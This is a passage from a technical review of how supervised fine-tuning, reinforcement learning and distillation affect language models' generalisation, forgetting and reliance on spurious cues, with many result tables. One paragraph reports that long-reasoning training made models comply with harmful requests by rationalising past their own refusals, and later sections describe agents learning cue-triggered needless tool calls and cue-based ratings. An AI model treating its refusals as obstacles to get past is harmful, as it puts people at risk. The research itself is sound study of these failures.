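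Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, suspected that such SFT runs were too short. They trained the same base model on 20,480 maths solutions, also generated by Qwen3-32B. After one epoch, or pass through the data, their results were much like those of Huan and colleagues. Maths improved a lot, while other subjects improved little or got worse. They then trained for eight epochs instead of one. The table shows both teams' results.

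| Test | Huan: before | Huan: SFT | Huan: RL | Ren: before | Ren: SFT, 8 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (maths) | 60.4% | 85.0% | 87.8% | 77.8% | 95.1% |
| AIME 2024 (maths) | 13.0% | 52.0% | 55.7% | 14.7% | 66.0% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 42.6% | 55.9% | 57.7% | 44.1% | 63.3% |
| LiveCodeBench (coding) | 29.7% | 21.9% | 40.6% | 37.5% | 55.1% |
| IFEval (instructions) | 69.2% | 42.3% | 70.0% | 64.2% | 68.9% |
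| HaluEval (truthfulness) | 35.7% | 2.3% | 40.7% | 54.7% | 72.8% |

The teams' starting scores for the same model differ by up to 19 points, presumably because they ran the tests differently, so the studies can be compared only by how much scores changed within each one. In the longer SFT run, every score rose, including the three that fell in the experiment by Huan and colleagues.

Some of those drops probably reflect wrongly formatted answers. HaluEval usually asks for a yes or no answer, so guessing would score about 50%. Factual errors alone can't explain a score of 2.3%, which suggests that the SFT copy seldom gave an answer that the scoring program could parse.

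On several tests outside mathematics, accuracy first fell during training, then recovered and passed the base model's level, a pattern Ren and colleagues call "dip and recovery". Responses became much longer during the dip and shorter during the recovery. At early checkpoints, the models often wrote long responses and repeatedly explored unproductive paths, as if they had copied the length of the teacher's reasoning before learning how to use it.

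Training for eight epochs adds updates to the model as well as repetition. To separate these effects, Ren and colleagues fixed training at 640 updates of 32 examples each. Eight epochs on 2,500 examples gave 59.9% on GPQA-Diamond, while one epoch on 20,000 examples gave 46.8%. Repeating the small dataset therefore helped performance in other subjects, whereas it should have hurt if SFT on long reasoning mainly taught the model to memorise the solutions.

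Training for sixteen epochs at a high, constant learning rate reduced performance broadly, including in mathematics. When Ren and colleagues kept the same problems but used human-written solutions from the NuminaMath collection, many of them short or missing steps, the 14B model performed worse than it had before fine-tuning.

| Solutions used for SFT | MATH500 | GPQA-Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
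| None (base model) | 77.8% | 44.1% | 37.5% |
| Human-written, mixed quality | 74.8% | 38.4% | 20.4% |
| Qwen3-32B's final steps only | 82.4% | 48.3% | 40.3% |
| Qwen3-32B's full reasoning | 95.1% | 63.3% | 55.1% |
| Qwen3-32B's full reasoning on a number game | 91.5% | 53.0% | 43.8% |

Ren and colleagues blame the harm on the low quality of the human solutions. Those solutions probably also differ in style from what a Qwen model would write, and the experiment doesn't separate the effects of quality and style. The last row is more surprising, because long solutions to the number game Countdown improved science and coding even though the game involves almost no mathematical knowledge. In Countdown, much like in General Points, the player has to reach a target with a few given numbers. The long solutions presumably helped because they demonstrate how to try something, check it and go back.

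Weaker models gained less from the same data. Performance also dipped and recovered in the 8B and 4B versions of Qwen3, while the 1.7B version gained little or got worse on every test, even in mathematics. The smaller models also kept writing long responses until the end of training. These results make it risky to generalise from small models, including the pair of 3B models on which Fu and colleagues based their trade-off.

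Ren and colleagues also trained the 14B model with GRPO, using the same problems and the same number of updates. SFT did better on all five reasoning tests, in mathematics and outside it, while results on general tasks such as instruction following were mixed. They don't treat this as evidence that SFT is better in general, because the two runs used different amounts of computation and GRPO is sensitive to the design of the reward. Huan and colleagues found the opposite result. Together, the two studies suggest that which method does better can depend on the set-up, even when the base model is the same.

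The longer SFT runs also made models less safe, which the reasoning tests don't measure. After long-reasoning SFT on mathematics, models were much more likely to comply with the harmful requests in HEx-PHI. Their reasoning included justifications for helping, such as that the request was for educational purposes. An automatic count found signs of such justifications in 67.3% of responses after SFT on full reasoning, 31.0% after SFT on the final steps alone, and 6.3% for the base model. Ren and colleagues suggest that the models had learned to persist until they got past obstacles, and that they treated their own refusals as obstacles too.

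The gains in science and coding show that a model can apply a way of working from one subject to another, but they don't show that it resists spurious features. For example, a model can improve at chemistry and still use every number in a word problem, including the irrelevant ones.

### Matching the number of attempts

RL usually trains on more text than SFT does. In a typical comparison, the SFT copy of the model sees one correct solution to each problem, while the RL copy makes eight attempts and learns from all of them. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines how much of RL's advantage comes from this difference.

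Training Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on the DAPO set of maths problems raised its average score from 42.7 to 50.9 on five maths tests and from 33.8 to 43.8 on twelve tests of general reasoning. The researchers then built SFT datasets from the same problems, each matching the RL run in a different respect.

| What the SFT data match | Size | Solutions included | General reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| The number of problems | About 15,000 | One correct solution to each problem | Below RL |
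| The problems RL solved at least once | About 10,000 | One correct solution to each | Better, still below RL |
| The number of correct attempts | About 39,000 | As many correct solutions as RL produced for each problem | Slightly below RL |
| The total number of attempts | About 138,000 | The 39,000 correct solutions and 98,000 wrong ones | About level with RL |

SFT with one solution per problem was already about as good as RL in mathematics, so the extra data mainly improved transfer. The last step is surprising because SFT makes every solution in its data more probable, including the 98,000 wrong ones. Hou and colleagues suggest that many wrong solutions still contain correct steps. A control experiment indicated that extra computation did not explain the benefit of more data.

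The source of the solutions also mattered. Hou and colleagues took solutions from Qwen3-14B, a stronger model, and from the copy of Qwen2.5-7B that they had trained with RL. With one solution per problem, those from the RL-trained copy led to better general reasoning, and a mixture of 70% from that copy and 30% from Qwen3-14B was better still. When they matched the total number of attempts, a 90/10 mixture did best, and the resulting SFT model surpassed the RL model on general reasoning.

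The exact proportions are probably not important, because scores on individual tests varied a lot between similar mixtures. On C-Eval, a Chinese-language test, the score was 28.2 with a 50/50 mixture of the two sources and 52.9 with a 30/70 mixture.

The experiment shows that a model can acquire the same general reasoning ability through the SFT loss, given suitable data, which is evidence against the idea that SFT's objective makes poor transfer unavoidable. It doesn't show that a developer can do without RL, because 90% of the best dataset came from a model that had already been trained with RL.

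Some of the improvement may again be in the form of the answers. On MMLU-Pro, a test with up to ten options per question, guessing would score about 10%. With one solution per problem, the model fine-tuned on Qwen3-14B's solutions scored 1.1%, the model fine-tuned on the RL-trained copy's solutions scored 19.4%, and the RL model scored 45.7%. The 1.1% score suggests that the first model rarely produced a readable choice, regardless of its knowledge of the subject.

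Hou and colleagues attribute the improvement to larger sets of solutions including more of the rare ways to solve a problem. They had Qwen3-32B label the methods used in each solution and found 138, a few very common and most rare. Datasets with more attempts per problem covered more of the rare methods, and models trained on them used those methods more often and with more success on questions outside mathematics. But they counted a method as covered if it appeared at least 100 times, so coverage would rise with the size of the dataset even if each method's share stayed the same. The result also doesn't show that the rare methods caused the improvement, because the larger datasets contained more of everything else.

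They support the explanation with a theorem about a transformer with one attention layer. In this simplified setting, a question has $K$ correct answers, each reached by a different method with its own cue in the prompt. Training prompts contain many cues, so a model can succeed by relying only on the cue for the most common method. That method accounts for a large share of the solutions in the SFT data, and every other method is rare. After one large training step, the SFT and RL models both give a wrong answer with probability at most $\log K / K$ on prompts like those in training.

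Each test prompt contains the cue to only one method, so no other method works. The RL model's error is of order $1/K^3$, whichever method that is. The SFT model does as well if the method made up at least $1/\log K$ of its training solutions, but it is right at most half the time if the share was $1/K$ or less. For $K = 100$, those shares are about 22% and 1%, but these values only give a sense of scale because the theorem concerns large $K$.

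RL spreads its probability evenly in this proof because every correct answer earns the same reward and the model starts with no preference between methods. A pretrained model does have preferences, and RL could strengthen them instead of evening them out. All the cues in the theorem are also causal features, since each one leads to an answer that is correct for its prompt. The SFT model fails because it learned too few valid methods, not because it relies on an invalid one.

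### Questions about cause and effect

Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed*, tested transfer between different kinds of questions about cause and effect. In the hospital example, half the patients are infected and staff usually put infected patients in ward B. An associational question would be how likely a patient found in ward B is to be infected (90%). An interventional question would be how likely a randomly chosen patient is to be infected if staff move them to ward B (50%, because the move doesn't cause an infection). A counterfactual question would be whether a patient who was exposed and infected would have escaped infection without the exposure.

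The problems in the experiment are more abstract. Each describes a network of ten variables that can be 0 or 1 and gives every probability the model needs. The model's answer must be within 0.01 of the correct value. Suppose that after an intervention, variable A is 0 with probability 0.83 if variable B is 0, and with probability 0.22 if B is 1. If B is 0 with probability 0.49, the probability that A is 0 is $0.83 \times 0.49 + 0.22 \times 0.51 \approx 0.52$. Harder questions require many such sums in the right order.

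Lu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Instruct models of three sizes on one kind of question at a time. The RLVR models wrote out their reasoning, but the SFT models in the main comparison learned to answer directly. The table shows each model's accuracy on the kind of question it trained on, with SFT first and RLVR second.

| Kind of question | 3B | 7B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Associational | 36.0% / 26.3% | 40.4% / 57.4% | 48.0% / 78.0% |
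| Interventional | 56.4% / 50.0% | 58.2% / 90.4% | 69.8% / 97.4% |
| Counterfactual | 10.7% / 7.0% | 15.3% / 13.6% | 18.1% / 16.4% |

In models of 7B parameters and larger, RLVR scored much higher than SFT on associational and interventional questions, mostly because it did better on problems that need several steps. Both 7B models scored over 99% on the easiest interventional questions, but on medium-difficulty ones RLVR scored 91.6% and SFT 13.1%.

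Much of this advantage comes from written reasoning rather than from RL. A 32B model that wrote out its reasoning without any further training scored 89.4% on interventional questions, above the SFT model's 69.8%. Lu and colleagues therefore ran another comparison at 7B. They sampled 32 solutions per problem from the starting model and used the correct ones for SFT. The resulting model scored 75.8% on interventional questions, which cut RLVR's lead from 32 points to about 15. On associational questions it scored 40.4%, no better than the SFT model that answered directly, so RLVR's lead there stayed at 17 points.

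The methods also differed when the kind of question changed between training and test. After training on associational questions, the 7B RLVR model scored 87.5% on interventional ones, compared with 70.2% for SFT with written reasoning. After training on interventional questions, SFT scored slightly higher on associational ones, at 42.1% to 39.7%.

RLVR trained the 3B model to skip step-by-step calculation on most associational questions. Lu and colleagues had another model, o4-mini, classify 80 responses to each kind of question. On associational questions, the share of responses that skipped the calculation rose from 19% before training to 83% after it. The starting model tried to calculate but rarely got the right answer, so those attempts seldom earned the reward. RLVR can strengthen a sound procedure only if the model sometimes carries it out successfully.

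The counterfactual results come closest to testing whether models use shortcuts. On many questions, the observation or the intervention does not measurably change the answer, so a model can ignore it and still be right. Lu and colleagues removed these questions from their main analysis, which left 712 of the 8,000 counterfactual test questions. The difference is clear in the results for the two larger model sizes.

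| Counterfactual questions | 7B: SFT | 7B: RLVR | 32B: SFT | 32B: RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 8,000 | 51.0% | 66.2% | 59.2% | 73.3% |
| The 712 that require using all the information | 15.3% | 13.6% | 18.1% | 16.4% |

On the full set, RLVR was 14 to 15 points ahead. On the 712 questions, it was slightly behind, by margins that could be due to chance. Lu and colleagues did not filter the training questions in this way, so a model could earn most of its reward during RLVR without learning to reason counterfactually. In the responses they read, no model attempted the standard method for such problems before or after RLVR, and hints in the prompt hardly helped.

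This result is nearly the opposite of the trade-off that Fu and colleagues described. The RLVR models were more accurate on questions like those in training, but had no advantage on questions where ignoring part of the problem gave the wrong answer. But the SFT models here answered without reasoning, so they don't represent distilled models well. With written reasoning, the 7B SFT model scored 10.3% on the 712 questions, below RLVR's 13.6%.

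The difficult sums also lowered the models' accuracy. On 790 simpler counterfactual questions, with three or four variables and no such sums, RLVR scored 84.9% at 7B and 99.7% at 32B, while SFT without reasoning scored 61.1% and 70.6%.

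## Experiments on training with the model's own outputs

GRPO trains a model on text the model has just written, which is called on-policy data. Several researchers think RL-trained models are more robust because a model that learns from its own responses changes only as much as the new task requires. Most experiments on this idea measure forgetting, the loss of skills the model had before training, so they provide only indirect evidence about causal robustness.

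### KL divergence and its two directions

KL divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are. For distributions $p$ and $q$ over the same options $v$,

$$D(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_v p(v)\,\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

The divergence between two distributions is zero when they are identical. Otherwise, its value usually depends on their order. Suppose a teacher solves a certain kind of problem with algebra or a table, equally often, and very rarely with an unsound method. One student has settled on algebra, and another uses all three methods equally often.

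| | Algebra | Table | Unsound method | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 49.5% | 49.5% | 1% | | |
| Narrow student | 98% | 1% | 1% | 1.59 | 0.63 |
| Spread-out student | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0.36 | 0.91 |

Forward KL, $D(\text{teacher}\,\|\,\text{student})$, averages over what the teacher does, so it is high for the narrow student, which almost never draws a table. Reverse KL, $D(\text{student}\,\|\,\text{teacher})$, averages over what the student does, so it is high for the spread-out student, which often uses a method the teacher avoids. Researchers call forward KL "mode-covering" and reverse KL "mode-seeking", where a mode is a peak of the distribution.

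Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on a teacher's responses minimises forward Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, because the SFT loss differs from it only by a constant. The first study in this section instead uses KL divergence to compare a trained model with the same model before training.

### Staying close to the starting model

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on three new tasks: mathematics, chemistry questions and using software tools. They trained dozens of copies with SFT or GRPO under different settings, then compared the best trade-offs each method reached between new-task accuracy and old skills. The GRPO copies kept nearly all of their accuracy on six tests of old skills, such as common sense and coding, even though their training had no penalty for moving away from the starting model. The SFT copies lost old skills as they improved on the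 new tasks, most sharply when the new task was mathematics, where they learned from DeepSeek-R1's solutions.

To find the cause, Shenfeld and colleagues built a much smaller task. A network is given a handwritten digit and must output any digit of the same parity, so for a 4 the answers 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 are all correct. Networks can therefore be equally accurate while differing in how far training has moved them from their starting point.

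Suppose the starting network, when shown a 4, gives a probability of 50% to 4, 20% to 8, 5% to 0 and 25% to odd digits (invented figures). A network that always answers 0 is perfectly accurate, but its divergence from the starting network is $\ln(1/0.05) \approx 3.0$. A network that drops the odd digits and keeps the other three in proportion is just as accurate, with a divergence of only $\ln(1/0.75) \approx 0.29$. Sampling from the starting network and keeping the correct answers produces this distribution, and no perfectly accurate distribution is closer. One of the SFT datasets labelled every even digit 0, so training on it moves the network towards always answering 0.

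*Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) gives a similar explanation using a simple linear model. Even when every example is correct, SFT also fits the arbitrary preference for one correct answer over another, and this can disturb predictions the model had already learned.

The network had also learned to classify pictures of clothing, and Shenfeld and colleagues measured how much of that skill it lost. Across SFT and RL runs, the amount lost followed a single curve when plotted against KL divergence from the starting network on the new task. A quadratic fit to KL divergence explained 96% of the variation, while measures of how much the weights had changed explained between 34% and 58%. For the language models, KL divergence explained 71%.

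They then trained networks by SFT on labels drawn from the closest perfectly accurate distribution, and these networks forgot even less than the RL ones. So SFT can in principle preserve as much as RL does, provided that its data are close enough to what the model would already output. SFT on responses from an RL-trained model also matched RL, much as Hou and colleagues found for transfer to other subjects.

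Shenfeld and colleagues also tested which part of RL keeps the model close to its starting point. On the chemistry task, they included a control missing from Fu and colleagues' comparison, a model fine-tuned throughout training on only its own correct attempts. It kept its old skills about as well as the GRPO model. A method that used fixed text from other models but also trained against wrong answers behaved like SFT. Forgetting therefore depended on the source of the text, not on whether wrong attempts were penalized.

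A theorem supports this result. When the reward is 1 or 0, policy-gradient training, the family of methods that includes GRPO, converges to the fully rewarded model closest to the starting one. But the proof requires the set of possible models to have a geometric property that neural networks generally lack. The theorem therefore explains a tendency, and a real GRPO run could converge to a different model.

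### Old and new modes

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) found the same difference in Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters. The table shows their results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in percentage points, where a negative loss is a gain.

| Trained on | SFT: gain on the task | SFT: loss elsewhere | GRPO: gain on the task | GRPO: loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
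| Instruction following | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| General knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Countdown (number puzzles) | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |

This looks odd in light of the two KL directions. If RL includes a penalty of strength $\beta$ for leaving the starting model $\pi_0$, the best possible model is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \propto \pi_0(y\mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

and maximising the penalised reward is the same as minimising the reverse KL, $D(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. A mode-seeking method might be expected to abandon old skills for new ones, while mode-covering SFT keeps both.

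Chen and colleagues explain the puzzle with a simulation that represents skills as bell curves. The target has one peak for the old task and one for the new. If the model has only one peak, learning the new task moves that peak away from the old task, and the intuition holds. By the time the model has learned the new task, its overlap with the old peak has fallen by 0.64 under forward KL and 0.70 under reverse KL. If the model has two peaks, reverse KL moves the second to the new task and leaves the first almost unchanged. Forward KL takes probability from the old peak to cover the new one, which reduces the overlap by 0.12.

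They argue that language models resemble the case with two peaks. However, reverse KL's protection was limited, since it also caused forgetting when they placed the new task further from where the second peak began. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) similarly argues that the KL penalty in GRPO protects old skills only if the old problems are similar enough to the current task's, because the penalty applies only to problems from the current task.

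The link between KL divergence and forgetting is weaker in Chen and colleagues' data, with a correlation of only 0.52 across their smaller models. When they trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on general-knowledge questions, SFT on a larger model's responses produced a larger KL divergence than SFT on the 1B model's own earlier responses (48.4 against 39.3) but a smaller drop in accuracy on other tasks (28.9 points against 34.6).

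The loss of 34.6 points is also surprising because the training text consisted of correct responses that the starting model had written itself. By Shenfeld and colleagues' argument, these are samples from the fully correct model closest to the starting model, so a model that matched their distribution exactly should have forgotten little. The loss probably came from how training fitted the samples. Two passes over at most five responses per problem, at a high learning rate, can push a model well beyond the distribution the samples came from.

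When Chen and colleagues had Qwen models write new responses at the start of each pass, SFT reached at least comparable accuracy on the new task with little or no forgetting. A lower learning rate also reduced forgetting, but in their SFT runs it reduced the gain on the new task too.

### Separating the text from the learning rate

Distillation allows a cleaner test than comparing SFT with RL, because researchers can change the source of the text and nothing else. In on-policy distillation, the student writes a response, and at each position the teacher supplies its own probabilities for the next token, which the student learns to match. The loss is

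$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\rho}\left[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} D_t\right]$$

where $D_t$ is the forward or reverse KL between student and teacher at token $t$, and $\rho$ is whichever model writes the rollouts. Setting $\rho$ to the teacher gives ordinary, off-policy distillation.

In *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026) varied $\rho$, the KL direction and the learning rate separately. They distilled Llama-3.1-8B teachers into Llama-3.2-1B students on medical questions, science questions and three-number Countdown puzzles, using learning rates of $1\times10^{-5}$ and $5\times10^{-5}$.

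The source of the rollouts made little difference to the best accuracy on the trained tasks, which averaged 72% with the student's rollouts and 73% with the teacher's. It also made little difference to forgetting. With either source, average performance on seven other tests changed by at most 1.3 points at the low learning rate and fell by 11.2 to 14.0 points at the high rate. With forward KL, the low rate avoided most of the forgetting with almost no loss of accuracy on the trained tasks.

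The KL direction mattered more for accuracy. Forward KL gave 71% to 73% in every condition, while reverse KL ranged from 35% to 72%. The gradients show why. Training changes the student's score for each token in proportion to

$$\underbrace{\pi_S(v)-\pi_T(v)}_{\text{forward}} \qquad\text{or}\qquad \underbrace{\pi_S(v)\left[\log\frac{\pi_S(v)}{\pi_T(v)} - D\right]}_{\text{reverse}}$$

where $\pi_S$ and $\pi_T$ are the student's and teacher's probabilities, $D$ is the reverse KL, and a negative value raises the score. For the narrow student above, which draws a table 1% of the time when the teacher does so 49.5% of the time, the forward value is $-0.485$ and the reverse value is $0.01 \times (-3.90-0.63) \approx -0.045$. Reverse KL therefore pushes the student towards the neglected method less than a tenth as hard. It can also produce huge updates when the student favours a token that the teacher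 considers nearly impossible.

These results show that a model can keep old skills without training on on-policy text. They don't show that the learning rate explains RL's advantage in the earlier studies, because Shenfeld and colleagues tried five learning rates for SFT, the lowest also $1\times10^{-5}$, and still found more forgetting than with RL. The teachers may explain the difference. Piskorz and colleagues used teachers from the student's own family, whose responses averaged about 100 tokens, so the text was probably more familiar to the student than DeepSeek-R1's long solutions were to a 3B Qwen model.

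*Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026) also found a difference that the size of the change can't explain. An SFT run and an on-policy distillation run shifted the model's outputs by almost the same amount (0.01093 and 0.01092 on a measure other than KL), but the SFT run retained 83% of earlier performance and the distillation run 95%. That experiment was small and didn't separate the factors as carefully.

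On-policy rollouts did help on harder problems. Piskorz and colleagues took students trained on three-number Countdown and tested them on four-number puzzles. Those trained on their own rollouts scored 10% to 15% higher with either KL direction, but this advantage didn't reliably last through later training. After 300 steps of RLVR on four-number puzzles, the best results came from students distilled on the teacher's rollouts, including some that had scored near 0% before RLVR. Several students distilled with reverse KL at the low learning rate improved quickly and then collapsed.

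The advantage may also be larger when responses are longer. In a mathematics experiment where the teacher's responses averaged 622 tokens, on-policy distillation with reverse KL gave the best MATH500 score. But all the conditions scored between 53.3% and 59.0%, and each was run only once. The learning rate again determined most of the forgetting.

### Keeping old skills also keeps old shortcuts

A model that stays close to its starting point keeps its bad habits along with its skills. Suppose the starting model tends to use every number in a word problem, and this makes it fail 60% of problems that contain an irrelevant number. If the training problems contain no irrelevant numbers, a copy that keeps the habit and a copy that drops it can have the same reward and the same KL divergence from the starting model. The argument from *RL's Razor* therefore gives no reason to expect training to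 remove the habit.

If the training problems include irrelevant numbers, the closest fully correct model cannot have the habit on those problems, and its divergence is $\ln(1/0.4) \approx 0.92$. In that case, the content of the problems protects the model.

Staying close to the starting model could still explain part of Fu and colleagues' result. If distillation adds spurious patterns from the teacher, a model trained with GRPO that stays close to the starting model will avoid them. But this can't explain why GRPO more than halved Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct's relative drop, because merely staying close would have left the drop almost unchanged.

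There is some evidence that on-policy training keeps a student from picking up a teacher's incidental habits. Piskorz and colleagues told a teacher to reason in Spanish and checked whether a student that had been answering in English would switch. With on-policy rollouts and reverse KL, the student mostly kept to English. In every other condition, including on-policy rollouts with forward KL, it switched almost completely. They suggest that the teacher still predicts English when the response so far is in English, and that reverse KL doesn't require the student to cover the Spanish alternatives. The language of a solution doesn't affect its answer, though, so this experiment tests style more than shortcuts.

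On-policy distillation can pass on other habits of the teacher. In *When Teachers Mislead*, Jiang, Ye and colleagues (2026) looked for positions in the student's output where the teacher disagrees strongly with the student and would disagree just as much without seeing the problem. Such disagreement probably reflects a preference for stock phrases or a familiar template. Ignoring those positions raised a 1.7B student's average on five maths tests from 28.5% to 30.4%. The positions made up almost none of the loss in mathematics after the early stage of training, but they persisted in tasks with images. The gain suggests that removing spurious signals needn't reduce accuracy, but Jiang and colleagues didn't test whether the student became harder to mislead.

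*On-Policy Distillation Meets Off-Policy GRPO* (2026), a study of search tools, found that models trained with on-policy distillation ranked unfamiliar search results better than models trained with off-policy distillation. But replacing the teacher's graded scores with hard labels gave the best results on familiar data and much worse results on unfamiliar data. The form of the feedback can therefore create a trade-off between familiar and unfamiliar data even within on-policy training.

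Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Better Answers, Weaker Evidence Control*, directly tested the effect of irrelevant information. They used a larger Qwen3 model as a teacher to train Qwen3-4B-Base to answer questions about scientific papers, and then altered the papers. When they inserted paragraphs from an unrelated paper, most of the accuracy gained from on-policy distillation remained. This is mildly reassuring, although a paragraph from an unrelated paper is less likely to mislead a model than the clause about small kiwis.

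The student did much worse when the fact that determined the answer was changed, such as from an improvement of 4.2 points to one of 2.4. The table's last column gives the share of originally correct answers that a model repeated after the edit made them wrong.

| Training | Original paper | Edited paper | Repeated the old answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 49.0% | 44.5% | 20.1% |
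| SFT on answers | 50.2% | 43.8% | 23.7% |
| SFT on the teacher's reasoning | 51.4% | 42.3% | 29.6% |
| On-policy distillation, reverse KL | 52.4% | 39.2% | 35.8% |
| On-policy distillation, forward KL | 50.7% | 43.1% | 28.8% |
| On-policy distillation, paired papers | 51.9% | 42.7% | 25.9% |
| On-policy distillation, teacher shown the key passage | 60.6% | 52.6% | 14.8% |

In the first four rows, accuracy on the original papers rises as accuracy on the edited ones falls. Fu and colleagues attributed this pattern to distillation, but here training on the student's own outputs made it worse than SFT on the teacher's reasoning did.

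The increase was largest where the starting model already favoured the original answer without seeing the paper. The share of repeated answers rose from 29% to 49% in the quarter of questions where this preference was strongest, and from 12% to 17% in the quarter where it was weakest. On-policy distillation strengthened an existing shortcut. Forward KL strengthened it less, which fits its weaker tendency to concentrate on what the student already prefers, but it also lost some accuracy on the original papers.

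Xu and colleagues trace the problem to the training data, which paired each question with only one paper. A student could therefore match the data perfectly by answering from the question alone. Lin and colleagues' fixed prompts had the same weakness. When each question comes with two papers that support different answers, a student that ignores the papers can get at most half right. Training on such pairs, with an added term that rewards preferring the answer each paper supports, recovered about two thirds of the accuracy lost on edited papers and kept 85% of the gain on the originals.

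Showing the teacher the passage that contained the answer worked even better. The student never saw this hint, yet it became more accurate than the starting model on both original and edited papers and repeated fewer outdated answers. Someone must mark the key passage in every training example, which is easier for questions about a document than for a long mathematical solution.

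## Experiments in which reinforcement learning learns shortcuts

If a cue predicts the correct answer throughout training, a model that follows the cue earns as much reward as one that solves the problem. RLVR should therefore be able to teach shortcuts as well as remove them.

*Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, by Cruz, Pona and colleagues, reports early controlled experiments in which models fine-tuned with RL were more likely to use features that were easy to extract after pretraining. This resembles the simplicity bias seen in supervised training. How strongly the training data supported or contradicted a feature also predicted whether the final model used it. In more recent studies, researchers plant a cue that is linked to the right behaviour during GRPO training, then break the link and test the model.

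### Cues that trigger needless searches

*Spurious Tool Use* studies agents, which are models that can call tools. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on 500 factual questions, where a web search helps, and 500 maths problems, where a Python interpreter can help. They added a cue to every factual question. The cue was a source label reading "WEB_INDEX_742" in one run, a "REFERENCE" tag in another, and an instruction to put the final answer between tags in a third. None of these cues makes a search more useful, but in training they appeared only on the factual questions, where searching helped.

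The researchers then gave the agents maths problems with and without the cue. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems that was not in the training data, the agent trained with the source label searched the web on 40.1% of the problems that carried the label and 0.9% of those that didn't, a difference of 39.2 percentage points. For an agent trained without any cue, the difference was 1.4 points.

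As a remedy, they had a language model judge whether each tool call was necessary and subtracted 0.5 from the reward for each unnecessary one. A correct answer therefore earns 0.5 instead of 1 after one unnecessary search, and 0 after two. The table shows how much the cue increased searching, in percentage points, and the agents' accuracy on problems with the cue.

| Cue | Test | Extra searches | Extra searches with penalty | Accuracy: no cue in training | Accuracy: cue in training | Accuracy: cue and penalty |
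|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source label | GSM8K | 39.2 | 0.0 | 86.8% | 83.0% | 92.8% |
| Source label | DeepMath | 19.9 | 0.0 | 59.0% | 53.4% | 55.2% |
| Reference tag | GSM8K | 20.1 | 0.1 | 89.2% | 86.4% | 92.0% |
| Reference tag | DeepMath | 7.7 | 0.2 | 57.4% | 56.4% | 58.6% |
| Answer tags | GSM8K | 9.5 | 0.3 | 89.2% | 81.6% | 91.8% |
| Answer tags | DeepMath | 21.7 | 0.0 | 51.2% | 48.8% | 55.2% |

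The needless searches did not always reduce accuracy much, because an agent can ignore what it finds and still solve the problem. The agent trained with the source label scored 83.0% on GSM8K with the label present and 84.4% without it, so a test that scores only final answers would barely detect this shortcut.

The penalty removed nearly all the extra searches, and accuracy was 2 to 10 points higher than for the unpenalised agents. In one case, the source label on DeepMath, accuracy stayed 3.8 points below that of the agent trained without a cue. That gap could be due to chance, since there was only one training run per condition and probably 500 problems per test.

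The reason the penalty worked is less clear. Training contained no maths problems with a cue, so the judge never evaluated the behaviour that the test measures. The penalty may have acted through factual questions that the agent could answer without searching, where the cue was present but searching reduced the reward. Or it may have made the agent less likely to search on any question. Results on factual questions would help distinguish these explanations, but the researchers report only mathematics results for the penalised agents.

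The reverse experiment produced no comparable shortcut. When the researchers put cues that suggest programming, such as the header of a Python notebook, on the maths problems, the cues hardly increased needless Python calls on factual questions. During training, the agent's accuracy on factual questions rose from about 45% to 75%, while its accuracy in mathematics stayed between 45% and 50%. The researchers infer that agents become more vulnerable to shortcuts as they become more competent with a tool. A narrower reading is that GRPO can tie a cue only to an action it is already reinforcing, since searching earned reward here and calling Python apparently earned little. With only two tasks, the experiment can't separate the effect of competence from the effects of other differences between the tasks.

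The meaning of the cue also mattered. The programming cues raised needless searches by at most 3.5 points when they appeared on factual questions, where the agent did learn to search. A source label probably has a larger effect because the model already associates it with the web.

The shortcut also disappeared when the training data contained enough counterexamples. The researchers used the answer tags as the cue and varied the share of cue-carrying questions that were factual. At 100%, 90% and 80%, the cue increased searches on DeepMath by 21.7, 12.1 and 11.7 points. At 70% it caused no increase, and at 60% and 50% the increase was at most about 2 points. The linear model discussed earlier predicts such a threshold, with the spurious feature dominating when $\beta_s(2\alpha-1) > \beta_c$. If that condition applied here, a threshold between 70% and 80% would mean the cue was 1.7 to 2.5 times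 as strong as the causal feature. The threshold's exact location is uncertain because each setting had one run of only 30 training steps, but the result suggests that a developer can prevent such a shortcut by changing the data, without using a judge.

### Cues that predict the right score

The tool experiments don't show a trade-off, because a needless search doesn't raise accuracy on familiar problems. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) did find one in *Of Chains and Gains*, where they used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, a model that reads images and text, to rate the technical quality of pictures. The model earned the reward if its rating was close enough to the average human rating.

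Li and colleagues added one of four cues to the prompt: a statement that the image came from a good or a bad source, a preliminary rating of 4.50 or 1.50, a neutral sentence printed eight times or once, or the letter A or B. For one model, the cue matched the image's quality in about 90% of the training examples. For a control model, they shuffled the same cues so that they were unrelated to quality. The table gives the rank correlation between the models' ratings and people's, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

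| Cue | In training | Test: cue agrees with quality | Test: cue reversed | Test: no cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source description | Predictive | 0.881 | −0.027 | 0.781 |
| Source description | Shuffled | 0.823 | 0.819 | 0.821 |
| Preliminary rating | Predictive | 0.878 | −0.011 | 0.760 |
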